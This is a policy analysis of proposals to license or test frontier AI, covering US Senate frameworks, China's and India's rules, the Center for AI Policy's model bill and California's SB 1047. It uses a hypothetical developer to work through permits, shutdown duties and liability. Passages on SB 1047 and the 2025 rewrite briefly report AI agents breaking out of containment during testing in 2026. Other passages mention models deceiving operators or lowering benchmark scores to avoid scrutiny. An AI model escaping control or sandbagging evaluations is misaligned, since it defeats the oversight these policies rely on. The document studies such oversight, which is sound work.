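Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, made a broader version of this case in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In Wheeler's experience, these licences ended up protecting the companies that held them by keeping out competitors, and broadcasters gradually persuaded the government to weaken or drop the public duties attached.

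The comparison with radio is only partly convincing. Two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place without interfering with each other, so the FCC has to turn some applicants away, whereas an AI agency could license every company that met the standard. Wheeler's point about broadcasters weakening their duties over time is harder to answer. A handful of very rich companies would deal with one small agency year after year. The framework's conflict-of-interest rules would stop officials from profiting from their positions, but the companies could still lobby Congress.

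Wheeler also argued that open-source models would make licensing impractical. He compared them to pirate radio and recalled that the FCC had once shut down a station consisting of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He quoted a leaked Google email that described the barrier to training and experimentation as "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop".

A laptop is enough to modify a model that somebody else has trained, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, so a licensing agency would still know whom to watch. Published weights are harder to control, because once thousands of people have copies, the agency can revoke the licence but cannot get the model back. It would therefore have to decide before release whether the model was safe in anybody's hands, with its safeguards removed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market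 think tank, thought Meta's open models would be an early casualty of such a regime. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which also released open models, objected that a licence could let a handful of companies continue cutting-edge research while shutting out everyone else. An American licence would also not bind a foreign developer that posted its weights online.

The critics are right that computing power is a poor measure of danger. But a company knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before starting it, and so whether it needs a licence. Nobody knows exactly what a model can do until after training. A sensible scheme could use computation to decide which companies must apply and capability to decide which get approval. Microsoft's interim proposal was a step towards such a scheme.

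### China and India

China already had a form of prior approval when Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 17, a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion or mobilising people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. This is formally a filing, but in practice companies wait for the regulator to accept it before they launch. The rules exempt research and products not offered to the Chinese public.

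China largely avoided the problem of the missing test by choosing something easier to test. A technical standard from February 2024 called for companies to check their models against a bank of at least 2,000 questions. A model had to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The government could write such a test because it had already decided what people may say. The same method is much less useful for testing whether a model can escape its developer's control. So China's experience shows that a government can require prior approval without stopping its AI industry, but it is little evidence of whether approval would prevent the catastrophes that worried Altman.

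On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. The advisory set no computing threshold and no procedure for applying. Since every large language model is unreliable to some degree, the advisory could have covered nearly all of them. Start-ups and investors protested, and a minister said within days that the rule was aimed at large platforms. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that asked for warning labels and dropped the permission requirement.

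India's rule was far cruder than any Senate proposal, so its failure is weak evidence against licensing in general. But it does suggest that a government should decide which models need permission before it announces the requirement.

### From "enthusiastic" to "disastrous"

In April 2024, Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, proposed a narrower plan with Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King. Their framework covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and addressed only the risks of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. Developers would need a licence before releasing a model, and licences would come in tiers. They could release a low-risk model with open weights, but might be limited to offering a riskier one to vetted customers.

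This was a clear improvement on the Blumenthal-Hawley paragraph, because the agency would have four specific dangers to test for and could use tiers instead of a simple yes or no. The senators left open whether the work should go to a new agency or an existing department. In December 2024, they and Maggie Hassan introduced a bill to set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later, and Romney retired.

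Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee. In 2023 he had told Graham that OpenAI would be "enthusiastic" about a licensing agency. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, asked what would happen if America created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) records Altman's reply: "I think that would be disastrous." Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, agreed. Smith warned against "pre-approval requirements", which Microsoft had proposed two years earlier.

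Cruz's question was loaded. Altman said that self-regulation was not enough and that some policy was good, but that he had become more afraid of rules going too far as he learned more about how the world works. His two statements may also be consistent, since in 2023 he had wanted licences only for systems approaching AGI.

However, his written evidence makes that defence difficult. In *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he told the senators that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. That brought the time for licensing much closer, by the test he gave Hirono. Altman mentions a $500 billion plan to build data centres and asks for more chips, training data, energy and supercomputers, but he does not mention licensing in the written testimony. Barrett had predicted that companies would back away when specific legislation appeared,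 but Altman and Smith did so before Congress had come close to passing any.

Senators had also changed their position. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said at the same hearing that he did not think anybody, even on his side of the committee, was proposing European-style pre-approval. In 2023, senators from both parties had asked witnesses to agree to it.

### Is compulsory testing a licence?

Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject with a bill in September 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a covered model, including by publishing its weights, without complying, and violators would be fined at least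 $1 million a day.

The department would test how likely a model was to escape control, deceive its operators, help a foreign adversary or damage critical infrastructure. It would use red teams, groups of experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and give the developer a formal report. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, including "licensing requirements". The programme would also prepare options for dealing with artificial superintelligence, including nationalisation. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

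The bill does not create a licence, because the department cannot refuse a release. Suppose Tern gives the department everything it asks for, and the department reports before the release that Tern's covered model can help attackers shut down a power grid. Tern can still release the model, because the bill requires it to take part in the tests but not to pass them. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* refers to "pre-market approvals" inside an energy agency, but the bill's text does not require the department's approval.

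The situation would be different if the department had not finished its tests by 1 March. The bill does not define "participate" or set a deadline for the tests. Tern could argue that it had cooperated fully and was free to release the model. The secretary could argue that a company is not participating if it releases the model halfway through the evaluation, or could keep asking for more information. Tern would probably wait, because it would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day that it was wrong. The department might therefore be able to delay releases, even though Congress had never clearly given it that power. *Review* (2025), from the security regulation blog Chemical Facility Security News, called the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" for roughly this reason, and said that active regulation was certain to follow.

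A year of the minimum fine would total $365 million, which is about 18% of Tern's $2 billion revenue but less than 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion. Biometric Update thought the fine would hurt even the largest companies. A court could impose more than the minimum, but the largest developers might find the minimum cheaper than a long delay.

The bill has two practical strengths. First, it can start without an agreed safety test, because its purpose is to gather evidence that Congress could use to write one. Second, the Department of Energy runs national laboratories with some of the world's fastest computers. Altman told the Commerce Committee that these laboratories were the only outside organisation to receive a copy of OpenAI's model weights, so OpenAI had already voluntarily met the bill's most intrusive demand.

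The bill's main weakness is its focus on the period before release. Daniel Ho of Stanford, one of Guha's co-authors, has urged lawmakers to combine testing with reports of problems after release, but the bill has no standing system for these. It also provides no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News points out.

The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 2938*, still showed no further action in mid-2026. Public opinion was probably not the obstacle. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Cruz should lose the chair when Democrats take over the Senate in January 2027, but the bill will lapse then too. The export-control order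 of June 2026 imposed a licence requirement without new legislation.

### A charter for every AI company

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, revived licensing in its broadest form on 1 October 2026. Her National AI Charter Act would require every AI company to hold a federal charter to do business in the United States, according to her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026). Despite its name, the Act is a framework and has not been introduced as a bill, though Jayapal and Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* have both called it one.

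Under the framework, a company would need a charter to exist as an AI company and would have to renew it every ten years. It would also need federal approval for each high-risk system, after demonstrating the system's safety in an isolated government testing facility. The government could withdraw the charter for especially harmful conduct, a drastic form of the revocation power that the 2023 framework left out.

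Under Rep. Pramila Jayapal's plan for federal AI charters, a new National AI Charter Authority, funded by charter fees, would decide on applications from companies worth less than $1 billion. Larger companies would need approval from Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Jayapal compares her plan to the chartering of national banks, but a regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issues those charters and can apply the same criteria to every applicant. Only the smaller AI companies would be treated that way under her plan.

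Big companies would presumably need an act of Congress for approval, which would require both chambers and the president to agree. Congress has not passed even one general law on frontier AI. Requiring a separate law for OpenAI, Anthropic and every other AI company worth more than $1 billion would likely lead to long delays and intense lobbying. If Congress failed to act, the charter system could force a company to close, whereas today it can keep operating. Some of Jayapal's supporters may see that as an advantage, but it would make a company's future depend more on its political allies in Washington than on the safety of its models.

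The conditions also go far beyond safety. Companies would have to reserve board seats for a union representative and a public-interest advocate, bargain with their workers, and pay for the copyrighted material they use. Executives would have to certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. No company could own both AI systems and AI infrastructure, such as data centres. According to Common Dreams, Lina Khan, former head of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the plan and argued that AI companies should have to accept public conditions in advance, as banks, drug makers and nuclear operators do.

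Khan's comparison supports the general idea of a charter better than it supports Jayapal's list of conditions. A nuclear operator needs a licence because its plant might melt down, and the licence mostly deals with that risk. Each of Jayapal's extra conditions may be reasonable, but each also adds opponents, and a company could lose its right to operate over a labour or copyright dispute unrelated to catastrophic harm. Romney's group had instead cut its list to four dangers.

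The framework also lacks the threshold that Altman, Microsoft and Romney's group all relied on. It applies to every "AI company" without defining the term, so a four-person start-up that builds a scheduling assistant on somebody else's model might need a charter. In 2023 Hawley feared a licence that only the major companies could get. The separate route for smaller companies might help, depending on the fees and paperwork, which Jayapal has not yet set out.

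Jayapal has been more definite about the largest companies. At an event on 1 December, she said that Amazon Web Services would have to sell either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems, according to *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026). Amazon has its headquarters in her district.

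## A complete model bill without a sponsor

Blumenthal, Hawley and Jayapal all announced licensing plans without statutory text, but the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, had written a complete bill by 2024. In *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, the group's founders wrote that they wanted to turn ideas for preventing unsafe AI development into legislation, and that governments would probably have to prevent such development for several years.

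The Center for AI Policy started in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience, according to a May 2025 fundraising appeal by its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe. Green-Lowe, a former product-safety lawyer, had joined to write the legislation. A draft was public by 11 March 2024, when the Center's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) linked it to an action plan by the firm Gladstone AI.

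The Center for AI Policy formally launched the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act on 9 April. The center's *Release* (2024) lists hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, and emergency powers among the act's provisions. The act also included a permit system, so it combined nearly all the strong proposals of 2023.

### Four levels of concern

The act would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, with a head appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Its senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years. These rules would have limited the companies' influence but also excluded many of the people who know how to test a frontier model.

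The administration would have sorted AI systems into four levels.

| Level of concern | Which systems | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | At first, those trained with fewer than 10^24 operations | Nothing |
| Medium | Those at or above 10^24 operations that do not belong in a higher level | Register the training plan, test the model every month, and stop and report if it scores 80% on a listed benchmark |
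| High | Those with an ability that could pose a major security risk, or at or very near the frontier | Get separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment |
| Extremely high | For the administration to define within 12 months | Meet deployment rules that the administration would write within 30 months |

The 10^24 threshold is a hundredth of the one in most American bills. A thousand of 2023's leading chips could have reached it in about a month, so the medium level would have covered many companies that were not close to building a frontier model. But the duties at that level were fairly light, and the act exempted existing systems. Developers of specialised tools, such as weather forecasting or fraud detection, could have used a fast-track form of less than two pages.

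### Tern applies for its permits

Tern, the imagined developer, wants to train a frontier model and release it on 1 March. The model is in the high level from the start.

Tern first applies for a hardware permit, which covers one cluster of chips. In its application, it describes how it will protect the chips from hackers and thieves and check the identity of anyone who rents them. If it later adds substantially to the cluster, it has to apply again.

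The training permit requires much more. Tern must state the greatest abilities it intends the model to have, explain why they are safe, and offer a theory that predicts how they will develop. It must also set a maximum amount of computation, a schedule, and a plan for keeping the model from escaping during training, and say what it will do if its predictions are wrong. If Tern predicts that the model will perform like a student in virology, and a test halfway through training shows that it performs like a specialist, the plan might require Tern to stop training and tell the government.

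Tern needs a third permit to possess the finished weights, and has to show that it can protect them from theft and keep them from anyone without a permit. It needs a fourth to deploy the model, and has to submit evidence that the model is "robustly aligned", meaning that it behaves as intended under any plausible conditions. It also has to explain how it will trace the model's use, monitor the model and shut it down if necessary. The reviewers consider whether the model could help build biological weapons, copy itself or speed up AI research.

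Three randomly chosen human officials, whom the act calls "AI Judges", decide each application with help from private technical experts. They have 60 days to approve the application, reject it, ask for changes or attach conditions such as an outside audit or compulsory insurance. The act recognizes that the administration may be too busy to meet this deadline. Tern can take a refusal to an appeal board and then to court.

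The deployment permit covers the final version of the model, so Tern has to finish training and apply by 31 December to be sure of an answer by 1 March. If Tern substantially changes the model in January to fix a fault, it needs a new permit. Four reviews in a row could take 240 days, although Tern could presumably submit some applications at the same time.

Tern now knows exactly what to submit, but not how good the submission has to be. The judges would score each application, but the act left the passing standard to the administration. The judges could also consider the company's reputation and resources, which would favour established developers and let officials punish a company they disliked. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework had also left the standard open, and the Center's full-length bill mostly delegated it to a new agency.

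Open models would have had particular trouble getting approved, because their developers cannot trace or shut down other people's copies. The act would have required the judges to weigh the benefits of openness and barred them from automatically rejecting open models, but an open high-concern model would have done so badly on the other criteria that approval was unlikely.

The bill's penalties were also inconsistent. A company that trained a model after the judges had refused a permit committed a felony, and the people responsible could go to prison for 10 to 25 years. Using or improving a frontier model without ever applying was only a misdemeanour, with a maximum sentence of about a year, so a reckless company might have risked less punishment by never applying. Deliberately lowering a model's benchmark score to avoid scrutiny was also a misdemeanour, even though the bill relied on those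 scores for its medium level.

### Chips, lawsuits and emergencies

The act would have required hardware monitoring, with the government tracking high-performance AI chips. Green-Lowe argued for this on the grounds that the government had no list of the country's data centres, so if it decided to halt AI development, it would need at least several months to hire experts and find out whom to stop. This is a good answer to part of the doubt about whether anybody could enforce a pause, but only inside the United States.

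The liability rules were among the toughest anyone had drafted. The act let both victims and the government sue, made liability strict as well as joint and several, and allowed punitive damages. A developer could not defend itself by saying that its model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen the misbehaviour. In the earlier example of the hospital group, Tern might have had to pay the full $10 million however careful it had been. But the act made an exception for "bona fide error", or honest mistakes. If courts had read that broadly, many careful developers would have escaped strict liability.

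If AI posed a risk to national security, the president could have used emergency powers for up to a year before needing Congress's approval. The government could have suspended permits, seized model weights, restricted access to chips, imposed a general moratorium, or taken any other action consistent with the act that the administrator thought necessary to prevent an imminent major security risk. Without a vote in Congress, a president could therefore have ordered a pause twice as long as the one proposed in the 2023 open letter.

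### What the critics objected to

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the act an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint is when the government stops speech before anyone has heard it. His objection is strongest where the act would prevent somebody from publishing a model's weights, and much weaker against a rule that a company must lock its data centre.

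Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation of technology, called it the most authoritarian technology bill he had read in his career. He pointed to the section on how the administration would make rules. Major federal rules normally take effect only after 60 days, so that Congress can review them, but the administrator could have skipped this delay to reduce a major security risk. And if Congress rejected a rule, the administration could have issued it again after changing one important threshold or consequence by 20%. For example, if Congress rejected a rule for models above 10^24 operations, the administration could have replaced it with a stricter one for models above 8 × 10^23. Chilson was right about this clause, because it would have made Congress's veto nearly worthless.

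The same section made it harder to relax rules than to tighten them. A court could weaken a stricter definition or scoring rule only with clear and convincing evidence that doing so posed no major security risk, or that the administrator had exceeded the agency's authority. That makes some sense if a wrongly approved model could kill millions of people. But a company harmed by a mistaken rule would have to prove the absence of a major security risk from a technology that nobody fully understands.

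Another critic, Matt Mittelsteadt, objected to a clause under which courts would amend any unconstitutional part of the act so that it still reduced major security risks as far as the Constitution allowed. He read it as a claim that AI was too frightening for the Constitution to apply. The clause did not go that far, since courts would still have had to stay within the Constitution, but judges would have been rewriting a statute, which is normally Congress's job.

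Some sympathetic readers had doubts too. One thought an existing agency could do the work sooner than a new one. Another complained that the act barely addressed other countries, where developers could still build what America had forbidden.

Green-Lowe answered the point about China in his 2025 appeal. He expected security rules for American data centres to slow the flow of technology to China and so widen America's lead. He also thought it very unlikely both that reckless development would produce an AI loyal to its makers and that three extra weeks of testing would let China overtake the United States. The security argument is plausible, but the testing argument depends heavily on the delay being three weeks, and a single review under the 2024 act could have taken more than eight. The testing argument also covers only superintelligence, and a Chinese lead in ordinary hacking tools could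 matter long before superintelligence arrives.

### The 2025 rewrite

The Center for AI Policy (2025) published a new version, the Responsible AI Act, on 29 April 2025, when Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress. Green-Lowe called it "more Republican-friendly" because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy.

The new version would require an independent auditor to certify that a frontier model had adequate safeguards against catastrophe. A smaller federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audit before issuing a deployment permit, and could demand more safeguards or block the release. This is still licensing, but private experts would do most of the testing. Green-Lowe argued that compulsory audits would also strengthen the auditors' bargaining position. Companies were giving outside evaluators limited access and little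 time, and evaluators could not insist on more because companies did not have to hire them.

The weak point is the auditors' independence. If a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, and the federal office needs enough expertise to notice. The bill therefore included special hiring powers, with salaries closer to what the industry pays.

The rewrite also covered far fewer companies. It exempted narrow AI and any developer that spent less than $1 billion on training. If Tern spent $400 million, it would need no permit, but under the 2024 act it would have needed four.

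The 2024 training permit at least required a plan for keeping a model contained, but the Center's descriptions of the 2025 bill concentrate on deployment. That looks like a serious loss, because a deployment permit would have come too late to prevent the 2026 breaches that began during testing.

Chip monitoring became more specific. Wholesalers would report to the government if they sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter, and the largest data centres would have to meet security standards and check who their customers were. A hundred of the leading chips of 2023 would need about eight years to complete a training run of 10^25 operations, so the reporting rule would have covered sales far smaller than a frontier developer needs.

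The changes to liability favoured developers. Private groups could sue under the bill only if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage, so the hospital group with its $10 million loss would have had to rely on existing law. The federal government could sue over major security risks, and the bill kept joint and several liability. It also kept the emergency powers, with compensation for innocent parties.

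### Four hundred meetings

Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) offered members of Congress "part or all" of the bill's text, in the hope that they would borrow from it. The bill had no congressional sponsor when it came out, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), an online post named after the bill. It does not seem to have found one later, since Green-Lowe's appeal lists the Center's achievements down to the number of podcast episodes but mentions no sponsor. Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) still offered the revised bill as a template, and the Center was willing to let congressional offices split it up or use it without credit.

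By July 2024 the Center for AI Policy was also promoting smaller measures. Its *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) called for cybersecurity standards, emergency preparation and whistleblower protection, and said the election year made major legislation difficult.

Green-Lowe counted 406 meetings with congressional offices in less than two years. He wrote that many staffers had never heard that AI might cause a catastrophe. When the Center raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, the usual result was "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". Offices responded better to compulsory audits and sometimes invited the Center back. He also said that three fairly senior members had accepted the Center's edits to their bills, though none of those bills passed. He would not name the members, so outsiders cannot check the claim or judge how much the edits mattered.

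He gave two main explanations for the lack of progress. Wars, budgets, leadership fights and the presidential election had distracted Congress. And in spring 2023, when lawmakers were most worried, the AI safety movement had no concrete policy to offer them and no network to promote one.

The second explanation is only partly convincing. The Center's bill arrived almost a year after Altman's Senate hearing, but Blumenthal and Hawley did not introduce a licensing bill even though they had staff who could have drafted one in 2023. Green-Lowe criticised the bill that Romney's group filed for ignoring the possibility that AI itself might turn against human interests, but its narrower scope may well be why it found sponsors.

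### The money runs out

The Center needed about $1.6 million a year for a staff of ten. In May 2025 it had $150,000, enough for roughly one more month. Meta alone had spent $24 million on lobbying the year before.

According to Green-Lowe, donors wrote six-figure cheques after half-hour calls in 2024, but the Center's funding then fell by more than half. Eight funders turned it down, including Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that had supported much AI safety work. He wrote that none had given him a specific criticism. Some preferred other projects, and some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer. He blamed a movement that paid for research and neglected advocacy.

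Green-Lowe was asking for donations when he wrote this, so he had good reason to look for causes outside his own organisation. A former colleague, who also wanted more money for advocacy, was more critical of the Center. The colleague said that it had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable jobs and lacked technical expertise, and that two founders had left early amid disagreements about its direction. The colleague also thought that funders set too high a bar for advocacy, partly because they feared that clumsy lobbying would make AI safety a partisan issue. The two accounts are compatible, but neither includes the funders' side.

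No member of Congress introduced the bill even in 2024, when donations were easy to get, so the lack of money explains the Center's closure much better than it explains why the bill had no sponsor.

The Center for AI Policy announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that it was winding down. In its last normal week of work, its analyst Claudia Wilson finished estimating what it would cost the government and the industry to carry out the model bill.

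## California's SB 1047: a shutdown duty and liability bill that was vetoed

While the Center for AI Policy was looking for a sponsor in Washington, both chambers of the California legislature passed a bill containing some of the same ideas. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, had introduced the bill, SB 1047, on 7 February 2024. It would have required developers of frontier models to be able to shut them down, and would have let the state sue developers who were careless about catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

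In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is called its author, and the outside groups that promote it are called its sponsors. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

SB 1047 would have required Tern to write and follow a safety protocol, protect its model from theft, test whether the model could cause "critical harm", and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. SB 1047 was not a licensing bill, so Tern would not have needed anyone's approval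 to train or release its model. New York's legislature used a similar design in the original RAISE Act a year later.

The final bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

### Five provisions, February to August

Wiener amended the bill repeatedly, and much of the argument about it concerned clauses he had already removed. The table starts with the text he introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The middle column follows the August changes listed in Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, published for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The last column comes from the text that went to Newsom, the California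 Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| Provision | As introduced in February | The August amendments | As sent to the governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| State agency | New Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | Abolish the division; give three of its tasks to an existing agency; enlarge a supervising board from five members to nine | Board of Frontier Models approves the existing agency's rules and guidance |
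| Full shutdown | Capability needed before training, unless the developer can first show that the model will not be hazardous | Remove shutdown and deletion from the remedies that the bill names | Capability needed before training any covered model, but only for copies the developer controls |
| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" that the protocol will prevent the harm | Replace it with "reasonable care" | Reasonable care, with four factors for courts to consider |
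| Attorney general's power before harm | Fines for any violation; injunctions only for harm or imminent risk | Limit fines to harm or imminent risk | Fines only for harm or imminent risk; injunctions on ordinary legal grounds |
| Joint and several liability | All defendants, for penalties; also affiliated companies that arranged their structure to avoid liability | Not on Calvin's list | Only the affiliated companies |

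The Frontier Model Division would have reviewed developers' annual certificates, issued safety guidance, accredited private inspectors and charged fees. It would also have advised the governor on when an AI incident amounted to a state of emergency. It would have had no power to refuse a model. That summer, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed placing the division under a new board. In August, Wiener removed the division from the bill because, according to Calvin, stakeholders worried about too much overhead. The existing Government Operations Agency would instead have updated the compute threshold, issued guidance and written binding rules for auditors, all subject to the board's approval.

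Some of the changes made the bill stricter. The Assembly committee's version required developers to hire outside auditors from 2028, while the final text required annual audits from 2026. It also required developers to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, instead of only filing them with the state.

### What "full shutdown" covered

The February bill defined a full shutdown as stopping a model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". A derivative could be an exact copy, a modified copy, or the model combined with other software. Tern would have needed to be able to carry out a full shutdown before it started training, unless it could make a "positive safety determination". That meant reasonably ruling out that the model had a hazardous capability or came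 close to having one.

The scope of the shutdown duty depends on who the "person" is. If it means the developer, Tern only has to be able to switch off its own machines, but if it means anybody, Tern also has to be able to switch off a copy on a student's laptop in Oslo. A company that keeps its weights private can more or less meet either requirement, while one that publishes them can meet only the narrow one. On the wide reading, therefore, nobody could have published a frontier model without first ruling out hazardous capabilities, which is hard to do for the most capable model in the world.

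Wiener fixed most of this in June. The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* limited a full shutdown to machines owned or rented by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It also excluded models that people obtained under a standard licence, meaning one that the licensor neither negotiates nor grants case by case. Most open-weight licences work this way. The final text, which was simpler, required a developer to be able to stop training and to stop the covered models and derivatives it controlled, so Tern could have published its weights and still met the shutdown duty.

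Open-weight developers had another reason to worry, though. Tern would still have had to take reasonable care to keep the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm, and anybody with the weights can cheaply train away a model's safeguards. If terrorists removed the safeguards from Tern's published model and used it to build a weapon, a court would consider whether Tern should have foreseen the attack and whether the model had materially helped. Since Tern could not withdraw the published copies, reasonable care would probably have required much more testing before an open release. That seems a fair consequence of releasing a model irreversibly, though opponents could call it discrimination against open models.

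The final definition of a derivative may have missed the most likely case. It included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, and terrorists would probably spend far less. This looks like a drafting mistake. Tern could not have relied on it, because a court might still have found that the original model materially enabled the attack.

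In other ways the shutdown duty grew. The legislature removed the exemption for models that a developer judged safe, so the final bill applied the duty to every covered model. The duty expressly required developers to be able to stop a training run. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would also have needed to be able to cut off customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model.

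The developer would have decided when to use the switch. Tern's protocol would have had to describe the conditions for a shutdown, and Tern would have had to consider whether shutting down would disrupt critical infrastructure. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly, unlike under the federal AI Kill Switch Act of 2026. Under the February bill, a court could have ordered a shutdown or even the deletion of the model's weights. The August amendments removed both remedies from the text, although a judge might still have ordered either through an ordinary injunction.

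Starting the shutdown duty before training was sensible, because a model can break out during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. But a shutdown switch does little good until someone knows there is a reason to use it. The bill's requirement to report safety incidents within 72 hours would not have helped developers discover one sooner, because the 72 hours began only when the developer learned of the incident.

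### Reasonable care, not strict liability

California already holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as the Senate committee's analysis points out, and the final version of SB 1047 applied much the same standard to catastrophic risks from AI. The text does not support the common description of the bill as a strict liability law. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar companies, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, but none of these factors was conclusive. The comparison with similar companies is the least useful, because a careless developer would look normal if the rest of the industry were careless too.

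Even the February text did not impose strict liability. Its toughest requirement, that developers "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, determined how many precautions a developer had to take, not whether it had to pay after an accident. A developer that wrongly judged its model safe would have lost the benefit of that judgement only if it had overlooked reasonably foreseeable risks or weaknesses in its tests. By June the bill also specified that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The August change to "reasonable care" was therefore smaller than it sounded, though it gave companies a standard that courts routinely use.

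One clause of the final bill came closer to strict liability. It barred a developer from releasing a covered model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm, without mentioning what the developer knew. Suppose Tern tests its model thoroughly and releases it with a flaw that nobody could have found. The attorney general could argue that the risk was unreasonable anyway. Tern would reply that a risk is not unreasonable if no reasonable company could have discovered it, and the list of care factors would support that reply. Tern would probably win, but the clause was unclear on this point.

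Under ordinary negligence law, a court might decide that an AI company has no duty to protect strangers from criminals who misuse its model. SB 1047 would have written that duty into statute, at least for catastrophic risks, and let the attorney general enforce it by seeking penalties, damages and punitive damages. It would also have cancelled contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its customers. It would not have given victims a new right to sue or changed their existing rights.

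In the case of the hospital group that loses $10 million when an attacker uses Tern's model, Tern would owe nothing under the bill if it had taken reasonable care and met its other duties. If Tern's carelessness broke the bill's rules and let the attack happen, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a later violation. With computing costs of $400 million, the maximum would be $40 million for a first violation and $120 million for a later one. This money would go to a state enforcement fund. To recover its loss, the hospital group would most likely sue for negligence under existing law, where proof that Tern had violated the bill would presumably help.

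Under the final text of SB 1047, a developer could be fined only if a violation caused death, bodily harm, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. This threshold was much lower than the one described in *Guide to SB 1047* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, which said fines would follow only if a violation caused or enabled critical harm. The bill's $500 million figure described the kind of disaster developers had to guard against, not the amount of damage needed for a fine.

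The February version of the bill included joint and several liability, so any defendant in a case could have had to pay the whole penalty. The final bill applied this rule only to affiliated companies that had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability, and only if that structure would stop the state from collecting. If Tern had put its model in a subsidiary with no money, a court could have made the parent company pay. But the bankrupt software firm in the hospital example was not part of Tern's group, so this clause would not have made Tern pay the firm's 70% share.

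### Lawsuits before anyone is hurt

Suppose a Tern employee tells the attorney general in February that the company has skipped its safety tests and will release its model on 1 March anyway. Under the bill as introduced, the attorney general would have had to sue if there was reasonable cause to believe that Tern was breaking the law. A court could have fined Tern up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, before anybody was hurt, but it could have blocked the release only in response to harm or an imminent risk to public safety.

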